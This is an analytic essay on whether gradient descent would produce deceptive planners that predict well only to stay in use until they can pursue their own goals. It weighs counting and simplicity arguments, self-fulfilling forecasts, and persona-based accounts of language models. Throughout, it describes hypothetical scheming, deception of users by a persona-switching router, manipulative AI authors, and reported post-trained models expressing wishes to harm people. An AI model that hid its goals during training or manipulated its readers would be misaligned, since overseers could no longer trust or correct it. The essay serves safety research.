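*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* is a discussion between Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob. It followed a talk in which Bushnaq presented training as a very rough approximation of the universal prior. Vaintrob objected that training can find a solution only if a series of small changes connects it to a typical starting point. He thought the solution a Bayesian learner would prefer is out of reach in any interesting real problem. Bushnaq agreed that his simplified account had left this out.

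Vaintrob's objection may be compatible with *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, even though gradient descent behaved much like a Bayesian learner in that paper's experiments. The experiments covered tasks on which the networks learned their training data perfectly, so they provide little evidence about solutions that gradient descent never reaches.

A simulated civilization would be at least as hard to find as the 50-bit rule. Simulating a universe with slightly different laws, or reading the right universe from the wrong cell, would not help predict the street at all, so no series of small improvements leads to the right program.

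A planner is easier to build gradually, because each part can be useful on its own. A network might first improve its forecasts by representing where a pedestrian is going, and later by comparing the routes she could take. Local search can also build something that searches in other ways. Hänni pointed out that evolution, which is a local search, has trouble producing wheels, but it produced people, who invented them by thinking.

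### The wrong prior

Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that, even without simulated civilizations, a network might generalize in ways that people would reject. He thinks fitting a network to data uses the wrong prior, because the functions it favours don't reflect what people believe about the world. Enough data would correct the difference on questions that data can settle, but people will also ask about things they can't check.

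*Notes on Learning the Prior* restates his argument in terms of inductive bias. Suppose the camera's owners train a network to explain changes in the traffic, but can verify the explanations only for some days. On those days, a function that gives true explanations agrees with one that gives whichever explanation the owners would find most convincing, so both fit. The second function may be simpler because it depends only on what the owners can see and judge, and the network may then use it on all the other days. This can happen without any planner that has aims of its own.

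Christiano's other concern involves a goal-directed agent, like the planner whose goal was an empty street. He thinks such a planner could benefit from a form of the efficiency gap, because it can work out better expectations about the world than the network's built-in bias provides. He proposes solving this by giving the outer system a prior so good that nothing inside it can predictably do better.

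To get such a prior, he suggested having people supply it. Suppose the owners have labelled pictures from summer and want predictions for winter. They would look for a body of background knowledge, Z, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

Here, xᵢ is a summer picture and yᵢ is its correct label. People judge how plausible Z is and which labels they would expect if Z were true. They then use the best Z to label a random sample of winter pictures, and a network trained to imitate them labels the rest. The network never has to extend a pattern from summer to winter, because people have done that.

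It is hard to say what Z would look like. A few pages of notes can't contain everything a network learns from millions of pictures. Nobody could read or judge a whole library, so people would need other models to summarize it. Christiano and Geoffrey Irving later suspected that Z would have to resemble the weights of the ordinary network it was meant to replace. Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, said that no version they had in mind seemed likely to work.

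Christiano was unsure how serious these problems would be in practice, but he saw a reasonable chance that they would matter. He keeps one part of the case against the universal prior, that a learner with a poor prior may come to rely on something inside it that has a better one. A network might still reason about possible simulators without running them, as Kosoy's summoned being did, but it would first have to learn how.

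The argument is also somewhat weaker for trained networks. The universal prior includes every program, so it certainly includes malign ones, and the dispute is only about how much weight they get. A trained network contains only what gradient descent has built, so anyone who thinks it contains a planner with a goal other than prediction has to explain why training would have produced one.

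## Whether training would favour a predictor with goals of its own

Suppose training on the street camera's pictures could produce either of two networks with the same low loss. One is a direct predictor, which works out what will probably happen on the street and outputs those probabilities. The other is a planner with some other goal, like the one that wanted an empty street, which predicts well only to stay in use until its forecasts can affect something. Which of them would gradient descent find?

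More recordings wouldn't settle this, because the two networks give the same answers. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk, Hubinger therefore treats it as a question about inductive bias. He compares it to training a network on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. Colour and shape both sort the training images perfectly, but he says networks always learn colour.

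### Counting goals

The simplest argument for the planner counts the goals it could have:

1. A network that predicts well for its own sake needs one fairly specific aim, which is accuracy.
2. A planner can have almost any goal that extends beyond training, because nearly every such goal gives it a reason to predict well for now.
3. Far more planners than direct predictors therefore fit the data.
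4. Without some reason to expect otherwise, training will probably find a planner.

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) makes an argument of this form about "schemers", his word for models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He puts more trust in a looser version. Because there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits this version is not especially principled.

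Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered the counting argument with a parody. Researchers trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that gets those 992 right can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other pairs, so the number of such functions has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of them are wrong almost everywhere else. Networks trained on this problem get new sums right, but by the same counting, the network should have memorized its examples and learned nothing about addition.

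Training can also reach the bad solutions. Other researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on a separate set of data. The resulting networks scored nearly perfectly on the training data but no better than chance on new data, and their parameters were usually close to those of the good networks. Ordinary training still found a network that was right 98.5 per cent of the time.

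Belrose and Pope think nearly every argument for taking schemers seriously relies on a faulty rule, the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another. The result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the only two possibilities are that an event happens or that it doesn't, the rule gives every event a probability of 50 per cent. Without the rule, they put the chance of schemers arising by themselves at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

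### What to count

Hubinger replied in the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay that they had counted the wrong things. He gave the example of a set of points that lie on a line. There are many ways to memorize the points and behave arbitrarily elsewhere, but many programs also draw the same line, because a short program leaves room for bits that do nothing.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Take all programs of 1,000 bits. If drawing the line needs 50 bits, the other 950 can have any value, so 2^950 programs draw it. Suppose that memorizing the points takes 300 bits, and that n further bits specify what to output everywhere else. There are 2^n ways to fill in those n bits, and each leaves 700 − n bits free. The number of programs that memorize is

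2^n · 2^(700 − n) = 2^700

Programs that compute the line outnumber programs that compute the memorizing functions by a factor of 2^250. This factor doesn't depend on n, because each extra bit of freedom doubles the number of memorizing functions but halves the number of programs that compute each one. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that learners generalize.

The same cancellation applies to goals. Suppose a direct predictor takes D bits, and a planner takes P bits plus g bits for its goal. There are 2^g goals of that length, and a planner with any one of them has a weight of 2^(−P − g), so the planners together have a weight of 2^(−P). They outweigh direct predictors only if P is less than D, however many goals are possible.

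Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made this point in a later comment, calling counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. In his example, the string "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and a program that contains only the shorter string takes whatever random bits come next as its goal.

One of the essay's authors saw no reason why arguments about Turing machines should apply to neural networks. The link between a function's description length and its share of parameter space gives some reason, though an inexact one. The parody refutes arguments that treat all functions, or all goals, as equally likely. It doesn't refute arguments that compare description lengths, but the variety of goals a planner might have doesn't strengthen those arguments.

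*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives a general form of counting argument that applies "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. For a network trained to predict, the dispute is mostly about whether such a reason exists.

### Whether a planner is simpler

In his simplicity argument, Hubinger divides a network into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. He assumes that any network that does well on a hard enough task needs roughly the same world model and search procedure, so only the objective differs in length. He doesn't expect real networks to divide so neatly.

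The network could have the whole training objective written into it, or it could have a pointer to the objective, as a duckling follows whatever it saw first after hatching. A pointer is shorter, but it can pick out the wrong thing, such as a human who was there when the egg hatched. The planner needs only some long-term goal, because its knowledge of the world already includes what its trainers want, and it can look this up whenever it has to act. Its goal therefore stays the same length however complicated the training objective becomes.

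This argument is much stronger for some tasks than for others. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe what people approve of, and 50 bits to describe a long-term goal. A network trained to win approval could then save 9,950 bits by being a planner. If the task is to predict, the objective might take only 30 bits, so the planner would already be 20 bits longer. It would also need machinery for choosing its own outputs by their effects, which a direct predictor can do without. (All these figures are invented.)

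Hubinger makes the same exception in the talk. He expects that pretrained language models won't be deceptive, mainly because their objective is extremely simple, although he adds that prediction can still be quite complex.

A critic later questioned whether the prediction objective is simple at all. The exact objective is to predict text that somebody collected and filtered in a particular way, and the critic didn't see why specifying this should take fewer bits than specifying how people rated a model's answers. The objection has some force against a network that represents its objective and then pursues it. Such a planner has to represent the objective and also know what the filtered text looks like, while a direct predictor that performs equally well only has to know what the text looks like.

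Carlsmith complains that these discussions are often vague about the kind of simplicity involved and how gradient descent is supposed to select for it. Hubinger uses "simplicity" to mean the algorithm's description length.

Belrose and Pope object to separating a network's goal from its ability to achieve goals, because this suggests a general engine with a slot for any goal. Such an engine is inefficient, because it has to keep information that would be useful for goals it doesn't have. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so they expect networks to specialize.

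They also doubt that an internal score would amount to a goal. Their example is a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it generated vastly more plans, it would find some that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having the staff clean the operating room repeatedly and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

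In *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue held at the end of 2023, the alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts that language models sometimes plan. He disputes that the planning would serve one goal in every situation. If it did, a model asked for help with mathematics homework would also be thinking about how to make more paperclips. The usual argument for a single goal is that it is simpler than a large collection of special-purpose routines, but Turner calls this incredibly weak evidence.

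The best evidence one participant could think of that training would favour a predictor with its own goals was that people learn partly by prediction and acquire some lasting goals. He thought this was worth a few bits of evidence, not enough to raise the probability above a few per cent. The other participant returned to the idea that predicting planners takes some planning machinery, and thought simplicity would favour using the same machinery in many contexts.

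A network that can work out which route a pedestrian will take to catch her bus already has part of what a planner needs, which would make a planner easier to build. But the network would still have to use that ability to choose its own outputs. If its forecasts are already as good as its knowledge allows, using the ability that way doesn't lower the loss.

### What forms first

Simplicity determines the result only if training reliably finds the simplest solution. Hubinger also considers the possibility that the result depends on the path training takes. There is evidence for both. Researchers fine-tuned several copies of the language model BERT on the same data, and the copies sometimes generalized to new tasks in completely different ways. But networks that learn arithmetic can seem to make no progress for a long time and then settle on the exact algorithm. In 2022, Hubinger leaned slightly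 towards thinking that the path matters little.

If the path does matter, he expects it to run roughly as follows:

1. Early in training, the network picks up rules of thumb that go with good scores. In a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand end, it learns to go right.
2. It also learns about the world, eventually including how its own training works.
3. It comes to know more about what its training rewards than its rules of thumb make use of.
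4. Gradient descent can close this gap by correcting the rules little by little, or by making a rule of thumb into a long-term goal. With a long-term goal, the network has a reason to use everything it knows about the training to get good scores.
5. After that, the content of the goal no longer affects the score, so gradient descent has no reason to change it.

Hubinger argues that the long-term goal is the easier change because it is small and brings a large improvement at once, while the alternative takes many corrections, each helping less than the last.

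The argument depends on the gap in the third step. If the network already does exactly what training rewards by the time it understands its situation, turning it into a planner would not improve its performance in training. Hubinger thinks the network is very unlikely to learn a complicated objective correctly that early, but that it might very easily do so when the objective is just to predict.

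The camera's network, for example, might first learn that each picture resembles the one before, then that cars keep to their lanes, and later when the buses run. Each discovery lowers the loss as soon as it changes the forecasts, so the network never builds up a large store of relevant knowledge that doesn't affect its forecasts.

The network would not learn about gradient descent from the pictures either. A language model could, because it is trained to predict text that includes machine learning papers. But it could know how people train networks without knowing that it is such a network itself, and Hubinger finds it unclear when knowing this would begin to improve its predictions.

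Even outside prediction, rules of thumb may be easier to correct than the argument suggests. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed to an experiment with the coin game, in which researchers moved the coin in about 2 per cent of the training levels. That was enough for the network to learn to collect the coin instead of going right. However, the network didn't understand its training, so the experiment doesn't show what gradient descent would do with a network that did.

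### The cost of thinking about a goal

Hubinger agrees that planners are at a disadvantage on speed, since they use computation on their goals as well as on the prediction, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. Developers build larger networks so that they can do more computation. He also points to experiments in which the smallest networks able to fit their training data did worst on new data, which suggests that a strong preference for solutions that need little computation would make networks less useful. Byrnes also thinks planners are at a disadvantage on speed, but perhaps only an infinitesimal one.

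For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that the planner uses 0.1 per cent of each forward pass to think about its goal, that the network's loss is 2 bits per token, and that doubling its computation lowers the loss by 3 per cent. Using the extra 0.1 per cent for prediction would then lower the loss by about 0.004 per cent, or 0.00009 bits per token. Over 10 trillion tokens of training text, this comes to almost 900 million bits.

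For a Bayesian learner, no saving in description length could make up for a difference of that size. But gradient descent doesn't compare finished networks by their total loss, and an improvement of 0.004 per cent has very little influence on any one step. Some tokens are also so easy to predict that the network has computation to spare, and using it to think about a goal might not increase the loss at all.

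The planner could avoid most of the extra computation by running a quick check for signs that training has ended, and thinking about its goal only when it finds one. But then the parts that do this thinking would never affect a prediction during training, so gradient descent would have no tendency to build them. If they already existed, later updates would tend to damage them, because the same parameters are also used in other calculations and nothing would correct the damage.

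Pretraining also corrects a language model at every token. If a planner sometimes misjudged what its goal required and gave the true next token too low a probability, training would adjust it immediately. By contrast, a system scored only at the end of a long task gets one score for thousands of choices. Frequent correction makes it harder for a partly formed planner to persist, but it wouldn't remove one that always predicted as well as it could.

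Belrose and Pope add two reasons to doubt that training would favour a predictor with its own goals. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to build. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a planner has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. Belrose and Pope suggest both reasons briefly without working them out. The reasons apply mainly to a single forward pass, because a language model can write out a long chain of reasoning over many tokens.

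### Pretraining and later training

Several of these obstacles shrink once developers train a pretrained model on its own behaviour. The objective may be as complicated as "do what people approve of". The model already knows a great deal about the world and machine learning, so the gap in Hubinger's third step could exist from the start. If the task is to achieve something over a long period, planning directly improves the score.

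In his best-known estimate, Carlsmith gave a probability of about 25 per cent that a model would perform well in training largely as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He assumed that the model was somewhat better than humans, pursued goals coherently and understood its own situation. He also assumed that its developers had followed pretraining with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's outputs serve as rewards, on varied and lengthy real-world tasks. We can infer little from this figure about a system that has only ever learned to predict.

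In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that larger pretrained models would become misaligned by themselves, with catastrophic results, at 5 to 10 per cent. He lowered this to between 1 and 5 per cent in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He argues that training on a purely predictive loss should produce a predictor, not an agent, and that this has remained true as models have become much larger.

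He remains most worried about reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. He had earlier given such training a 20 to 25 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. A model trained to run a business at a profit, for example, would get higher scores for gathering money and influence. He thinks developers had done little training of this sort by late 2025, so the absence of models that seek money and influence was not strong evidence against their appearing later.

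### Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor might also steer events without having any goal except accuracy. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a start-up building a machine to answer questions about the future. An intern points out that once everybody uses it, its answers will shape events. If it forecasts that stocks will rise, people will buy them and they will rise, and a forecast of a fall would come true in the same way. The machine could give several answers that would each come true, and something has to determine which one it gives.

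The camera's owners could run into the same problem. Suppose that every Friday they publish the probability that the street will be busy on Saturday. Market traders read the forecast and set up their stalls only if it is above 50 per cent. Rain sometimes keeps shoppers away, so even with the stalls the street has only a 90 per cent chance of being busy. Without them, the chance is 1 per cent.

| Published forecast | Traders | Actual chance of a busy street | Expected log loss |
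|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Set up stalls | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | Stay at home | 1% | 0.08 bits |

Suppose a predictor can forecast either that a street market will stay open or that the street will be empty, and either forecast would prove exactly right once the owners published it. A predictor that chose between them by expected loss would always choose the second, because an empty street is easier to predict. The market would then close, although nobody wanted that, and the predictor would still have an excellent record of accuracy.

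*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, gives a general reason to worry about this. The easiest worlds to predict are very stable ones, and these are not usually good for people, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People would try to avoid acting on a forecast that led to an obviously terrible outcome. The predictor would therefore do best with a future that was easy to predict and looked good to the people reading the forecast, whether or not it was good.

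Whether training creates this incentive depends on where the data come from. If the owners train the network on a fixed set of old pictures, its forecasts can't affect whether the traders came. The network that best matches what happened gets the lowest loss, so training does not reward making the street easier to predict.

Suppose the owners keep training the network on each Saturday's pictures after they begin to publish its forecasts. Standard gradient descent treats the result as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. If the forecast starts at 60 per cent, the traders come, the street is usually busy and the forecast rises towards 90 per cent. If it starts at 40 per cent, the traders stay at home and the forecast falls towards 1 per cent. The forecasts become self-fulfilling, but training never compares the losses in the two cases, so it doesn't favour the empty street.

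A preference between the forecasts appears when something compares them. Suppose the owners run one copy of the network on each of 100 streets, and half the copies settle on each forecast. If the owners keep the 50 copies with the lowest loss, they will almost certainly keep the ones that emptied their streets. Reinforcement learning could have the same effect if it treated each forecast as an action, tried different ones and rewarded low loss. An inner optimizer whose goal was accuracy could also deliberately choose the forecast that empties the street, once it knew that traders read its forecasts.

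A network trained only on old data might still take its own influence into account after its release. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that such a network has never seen a case where its own prediction affected the result. The data therefore don't favour either considering this influence or ignoring it. They may well include people reasoning about how a published forecast will change events, so the network could learn to reason the same way about its own predictions.

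The paper assumes for most of its argument that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best possible prediction on its own and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Myopia would stop a language model from steering a long text towards something repetitive. It wouldn't save the street market, because a single forecast there affects its own result.

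One remedy is to prevent some forecasts from affecting anything. The owners could pick one Friday in 20 at random, keep that week's forecast secret and train the network only on those weeks. The forecasts would then describe what happens when nobody has seen one, which is not quite what the traders want to know. The remedy would also fail if the traders could consult another company's predictor. If that predictor worked similarly, the network could treat its own secret forecast as a good guide to the one the traders had read. The forecast with the lowest expected loss would then again be an empty street.

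## Characters a language model portrays and the model that predicts them

People write with goals in mind, and a language model learns to predict what they write. It can therefore produce text that serves a goal, sometimes skilfully, even if no part of the model uses predictions to pursue its own goals.

Suppose a user gives a model the opening of a letter. The writer says he is a solicitor dealing with the estate of Mrs Hall's late husband, and asks her to tell nobody at the bank. The model continues the letter by reassuring Mrs Hall, inventing a deadline and asking for a £2,000 fee. Every sentence serves a swindler's plan, but the model only has to work out who is probably writing and what that person would write next:

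P(next words | text) = Σ P(author | text) · P(next words | text, author)

This is a Bayesian mixture whose hypotheses are possible authors. In an invented example, the model starts with a 90 per cent probability that the writer is an honest solicitor and a 10 per cent probability that he is a swindler. Honest solicitors ask for secrecy in one letter in 1,000, and swindlers in one in ten. Once the writer asks for secrecy, the probability that he is a swindler rises to about 92 per cent. If swindlers go on to ask for money 60 per cent of the time and solicitors 2 per cent, the probability that he will ask for money rises from 8 to 55 per cent.

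A real network has no list of authors, but to predict well it has to do something with a similar effect. The calculation doesn't depend on whether Mrs Hall pays, but she could still lose her money if someone sent her the letter.

A language model needs to represent what characters want and know to write ordinary fiction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. A Claude model that had only been pretrained continued the story by having David, who secretly wanted the job himself, write a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model had to represent what David wanted and what Linda didn't know.

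### Whose goal it is

One way to tell a character's goal from the model's own goal is to change the prompt. The table compares an accurate model with one whose goal is for the swindler to get his money.

| Text to continue | Accurate model | Model that wants the swindle to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The swindler's letter | Asks for the fee | Asks for the fee |
| A letter from Mrs Hall's daughter | Warns her convincingly | Warns her weakly |
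| A bank's leaflet about fraud | Lists requests for secrecy as a warning sign | Leaves them out |

The swindler's letter doesn't show whether the model is only portraying a character with a goal or has a goal of its own. A character's goal disappears or reverses when the model portrays a different writer. If the model had its own goal, that goal would persist across prompts and change the model's predictions where accuracy and the goal conflict.

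Persistence alone isn't enough, since a model might be polite in every context because its training text was polite. A wrong prediction alone isn't enough either, since it may be an ordinary mistake. The test also misses a planner that predicts accurately for now and waits for a better opportunity.

Some alarming outputs look like roles when judged this way. Marks and colleagues began a response for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its secret goal. The model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. The prompt implied that there was a secret goal, and the model filled in a likely one. *nostalgebraist's shortform* reports that the same model readily acted deceptively when a prompt set up a more emotional and egotistical version of Claude.

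### Simulators and role play

Much of the early writing on AI safety divided future systems into agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. In September 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that language models are none of these, as Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains.

Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rock and a person, but only the person has goals. Similarly, the same model can continue a swindler's letter or a daughter's letter. A character appears over many tokens, while the rule that predicts each token stays the same.

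In 2023, Murray Shanahan and co-authors described chatbots in terms of role play. Marks and colleagues list this work as a forerunner of their own account.

### The actress

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replied that predicting people can require more ability than they have. Someone who writes down two prime numbers and their product only has to multiply. If the product comes first in the text, a predictor has to factor it to predict the primes. Factoring 8,633 (89 × 97) is easy, but no known method is practical when the primes are large enough.

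Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary writing. A scientist reports a result after running the experiment, while a model has to predict it without running the experiment. A person can spend an hour on a verse that a model has to predict in a few hundred steps per token. The model also has to predict which mistakes people will make, and a model that could do that would not be as error-prone as the people it portrayed.

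Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disagreed about how much its argument shows. One pointed out that the title makes a claim about what the networks are, while the examples concern only the task that trains them. Another objected to comparing near-perfect text prediction with ordinary human performance, because people don't perform their own tasks perfectly either. Defenders answered that the argument was only that the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

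That narrower claim seems right, but it is about ability, and being able to factor a number doesn't give a system a goal that the factors would serve. The disagreement with Janus is also partly about what "simulator" means. A commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* quotes Janus's definition, which counts any model trained with a predictive loss on this kind of data as a simulator, whatever its architecture. The definition doesn't require the model to reproduce a person's thoughts step by step.

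*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar as an individual. Learning this doesn't make her drunk. If it did, she might confuse one customer with another and her predictions would get worse, so training would correct the change. The supplement concludes that a model's kind or angry words reveal little about what produces them, which is probably unlike a human.

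The comparison between a language model and an actress is a good reason not to infer the model's nature from its characters. It isn't evidence that the model has goals, because a real actress has a life and wishes before she takes any role. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between a pessimist and a doubter, the doubter also finds the comparison with an alien actress unconvincing.

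Training would also tend to correct an actress whose own goal made her predictions worse, though not one who always predicted as well as she could. Either actress would have trouble carrying a plan from one token to the next. A transformer can reuse intermediate results from earlier tokens, but those results feed only into later layers, so a chain of thought with more steps than the network has layers must pass through the text. During pretraining, somebody else wrote that text, so she couldn't use it to record her plan.

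### Selecting a persona

Most people now encounter language models as assistants. Developers make these assistants by training a pretrained model further on its responses in conversations, which is called post-training. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, argue that post-training mostly refines one character, which they call the Assistant.

In their account, pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, the characters it can portray. Each post-training example then raises the probability of the personas most likely to have given its response, much as the request for secrecy changed the probabilities of who might have written Mrs Hall's letter.

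The account helps explain a surprising result from other researchers, who trained models to write insecure code without disclosing it. The models then sometimes expressed a desire to harm people. On this account, the training had made malicious personas more likely. Models did not show this broader change when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code, because writing it on request doesn't suggest malice.

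A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The persona selection model* thought the theory could explain a model staying harmless after training on insecure code just as well as it explains one becoming malicious, because most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. A co-author replied that the training examples inserted security flaws for no apparent reason, and that the theory predicts only an increase in malicious behaviour.

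Both points can be true. If one persona in 1,000 is malicious and malicious ones are ten times as likely to write such code, a single example raises their share to about 1 per cent. That is a tenfold increase, but harmless personas still make up the other 99 per cent. Without figures for the personas, the theory gives the direction of the change but not its size, and the commenter reasonably asked for predictions made in advance.

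The commenter found another result harder to explain away. Models trained to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states.

### Goals outside the persona

Even if the Assistant character explains most of what a chatbot does, the model might also have goals that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities and are unsure which is closest to the truth. They use "agency" to mean roughly the behaviour of a consequentialist.

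| View | Where the goals are |
|---|---|
| Operating system | In the characters; the model only runs them |
| Router | Partly in a simple mechanism that chooses between characters |
| Actor | In another human-like character, who plays the Assistant |
| Narrative | In the direction of the story that the model predicts |
| Shoggoth | In the model itself, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons |

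The last view is named after a monster in horror fiction and is the closest to Yudkowsky's actress. Marks and colleagues illustrate the router with a hypothetical model that can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training rewards the model for being knowledgeable but denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray Alice on most questions and switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. This would deceive the user, even though neither Alice nor Bob had lied.

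A router could pursue an aim across many characters, for example by switching between them to keep a user talking. Its aim would pass the test of persistence. But developers could probably predict a simple router's aim from the post-training, and the router might stop working in unfamiliar situations.

Marks and colleagues ran an experiment that compares accuracy with an apparent preference. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means a probability question about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, and the model must continue the user's message.

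Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a probability of 88 per cent to a coin landing heads, which went with the more agreeable of two tasks, and 1 per cent to tails. The preference for the more agreeable task appeared across 50 variants, which changed the tasks and which side of the coin went with each. The pretrained model from which Anthropic made Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

If the coin is fair, the preference makes Sonnet 4.5's forecast much less accurate. Its average log loss, counting only the probability on heads and tails, would be about 3.2 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for an even forecast. So post-training had produced something that makes predictions less accurate, even outside the Assistant's own words.

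Marks and colleagues suggest three explanations for the experiment's result that don't require an agent behind the Assistant. The model itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, it may predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them. They also note, as evidence against the shoggoth view, that post-trained models usually continue ordinary documents much as pretrained models do. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the words as part of a computer file and completed the file.

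They also give reasons to expect most agency to stay within personas. Pretraining has already taught the model to portray many kinds of agent, so adapting one is probably easier than building a new one. They expect this reason to weaken if post-training tasks become very unlike anything a person does, and more post-training could give new goals more chance to form. In their experience, scaling up post-training during 2025 did not make the persona account a worse guide.

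Their discussion leaves aside the possibility that a model is already an agent after pretraining and uses its predictions to pursue its own goals. The forecasts of even odds for the coin are slight evidence against this, but a planner waiting for a better opportunity would also have given even odds.

### Predicting a manipulative author

An accurate predictor with no goals could still output manipulative text if it is predicting what a manipulative agent would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what kind of world would contain it. If AI systems write much of the text in that world, the most likely author may be one of them, and the model would then predict what that system would write.

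When asked to continue an article called "The future of AI", a version of GPT-3.5 wrote several paragraphs and ended by attributing the article to an AI writer. This early example is only suggestive, because training after pretraining may have encouraged the attribution.

The quality of the requested text also affects how likely it is to have AI authors. The players of an exceptionally strong game of chess were almost certainly human in 1990 and almost certainly machines by 2022. Similarly, asking for an extraordinary piece of research makes AI authors more likely. The figures below, all invented, are for a full solution to a hard research problem.

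| Author | Share of all posts | Chance that a post contains what looks like a full solution | Share of such posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 33% |
| Trustworthy AI | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 33% |
| Manipulative AI | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |

The probability that the predicted author is a manipulative AI rises from 0.1 per cent to about a third, because such an AI can write something that only looks like a solution. Asking for text from the future increases the risk. If AI systems wrote 90 per cent of the text in 2050 and a tenth of them were manipulative, even an ordinary request for text from that year would produce a manipulative author 9 per cent of the time.

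A malign superintelligence might target the predictor's users just by publishing work that would mislead people who saw a prediction of it years earlier. The training data doesn't need to contain any text by such an AI, because the model only has to understand that one could exist and what it might try to do. The predictor also doesn't need to be as capable as the AI it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares it to a human researcher who does their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though they have only human abilities.

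The method therefore seems safe only if the future is already likely to be safe. If dangerous AI is likely, people who want predictions of good research to help them avoid it would get dangerous text.

### Asking for human authors

The main remedy is to condition the model on situations in which people do the work without help from AI. A user could ask for research from an alternative present in which the field is more advanced. But a full solution appearing today would be so surprising that a hidden AI might still be the best explanation.

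Users also have to condition on what the training data could have recorded rather than on the facts themselves. A manipulative AI can falsely state that a human wrote its post. If every honest post carries that statement and nine in ten manipulative posts do too, the statement lowers the odds of manipulation by only a tenth. The statement would have to be about 50 times rarer on manipulative posts than on honest ones to reduce the manipulative AI's share in the table from a third to 1 per cent.

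Dates and web addresses are harder to fake if developers attach them to all the training data and keep them accurate. A user could then request a post from a particular site on a particular date. The model might still assign some probability to the post being mislabelled, and a correct address wouldn't show that the person who posted the text wrote it without help.

A model that has seen only past data may treat text with a future date as fiction. An earlier GPT-3.5 model often judged news articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it sometimes judged the same article authentic when it was dated 2100. Training on documents in chronological order might teach a model to predict forwards in time. This would make the model more useful, but it would also let it predict text from futures with many AI authors.

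A user can add observations, such as signed endorsements from researchers or reports of the post on several days. These help rule out jokes and fiction but are less useful against a capable manipulator, who could arrange some of them. If the observations are too unlikely in combination, the model may instead treat the text as a prompt and predict how a longer prompt would continue. Developers could remove the training data that makes the desired situation implausible, provided the model doesn't learn to predict the filtering.

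Asking for less is a more dependable way to reduce the risk. Suppose the user wants a modest result that appears in 1 in 1,000 human posts and 1 in 100 AI posts, whether or not the AI is trustworthy. Given the shares of posts in the table, the chance of a manipulative author falls to about 0.9 per cent. But a project that needed 100 such results would have about a 60 per cent chance of including at least one from a manipulative author, if the chances were independent. Asking for less works best for tasks that people could nearly have done anyway.

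### How far the likeness to simulated civilisations goes

This is the closest analogue in language models to Christiano's argument about the universal prior. In both cases, an agent writes for people who will consult a predictor, and the predictor passes on the message because doing so makes its predictions more accurate, even if there is no inner optimizer.

A predicted person could resemble a member of one of Christiano's civilisations. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a hypothetical company run by predicting an interview with a successful executive such as Bill Gates. The questions might be so odd that the predicted Gates would conclude he was in a simulation. The belief would be harmless by itself, but he might then choose his answers to influence the people reading them.

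The manipulative author differs from the civilisation in where its influence comes from. The civilisation gets its weight from having a short description, so it can compete with the intended generator for almost any important data, regardless of what is common in our world. The author's weight depends on ordinary evidence about who writes what in the user's world. If such authors are rare there and the request is modest, an accurate predictor will rarely portray one.

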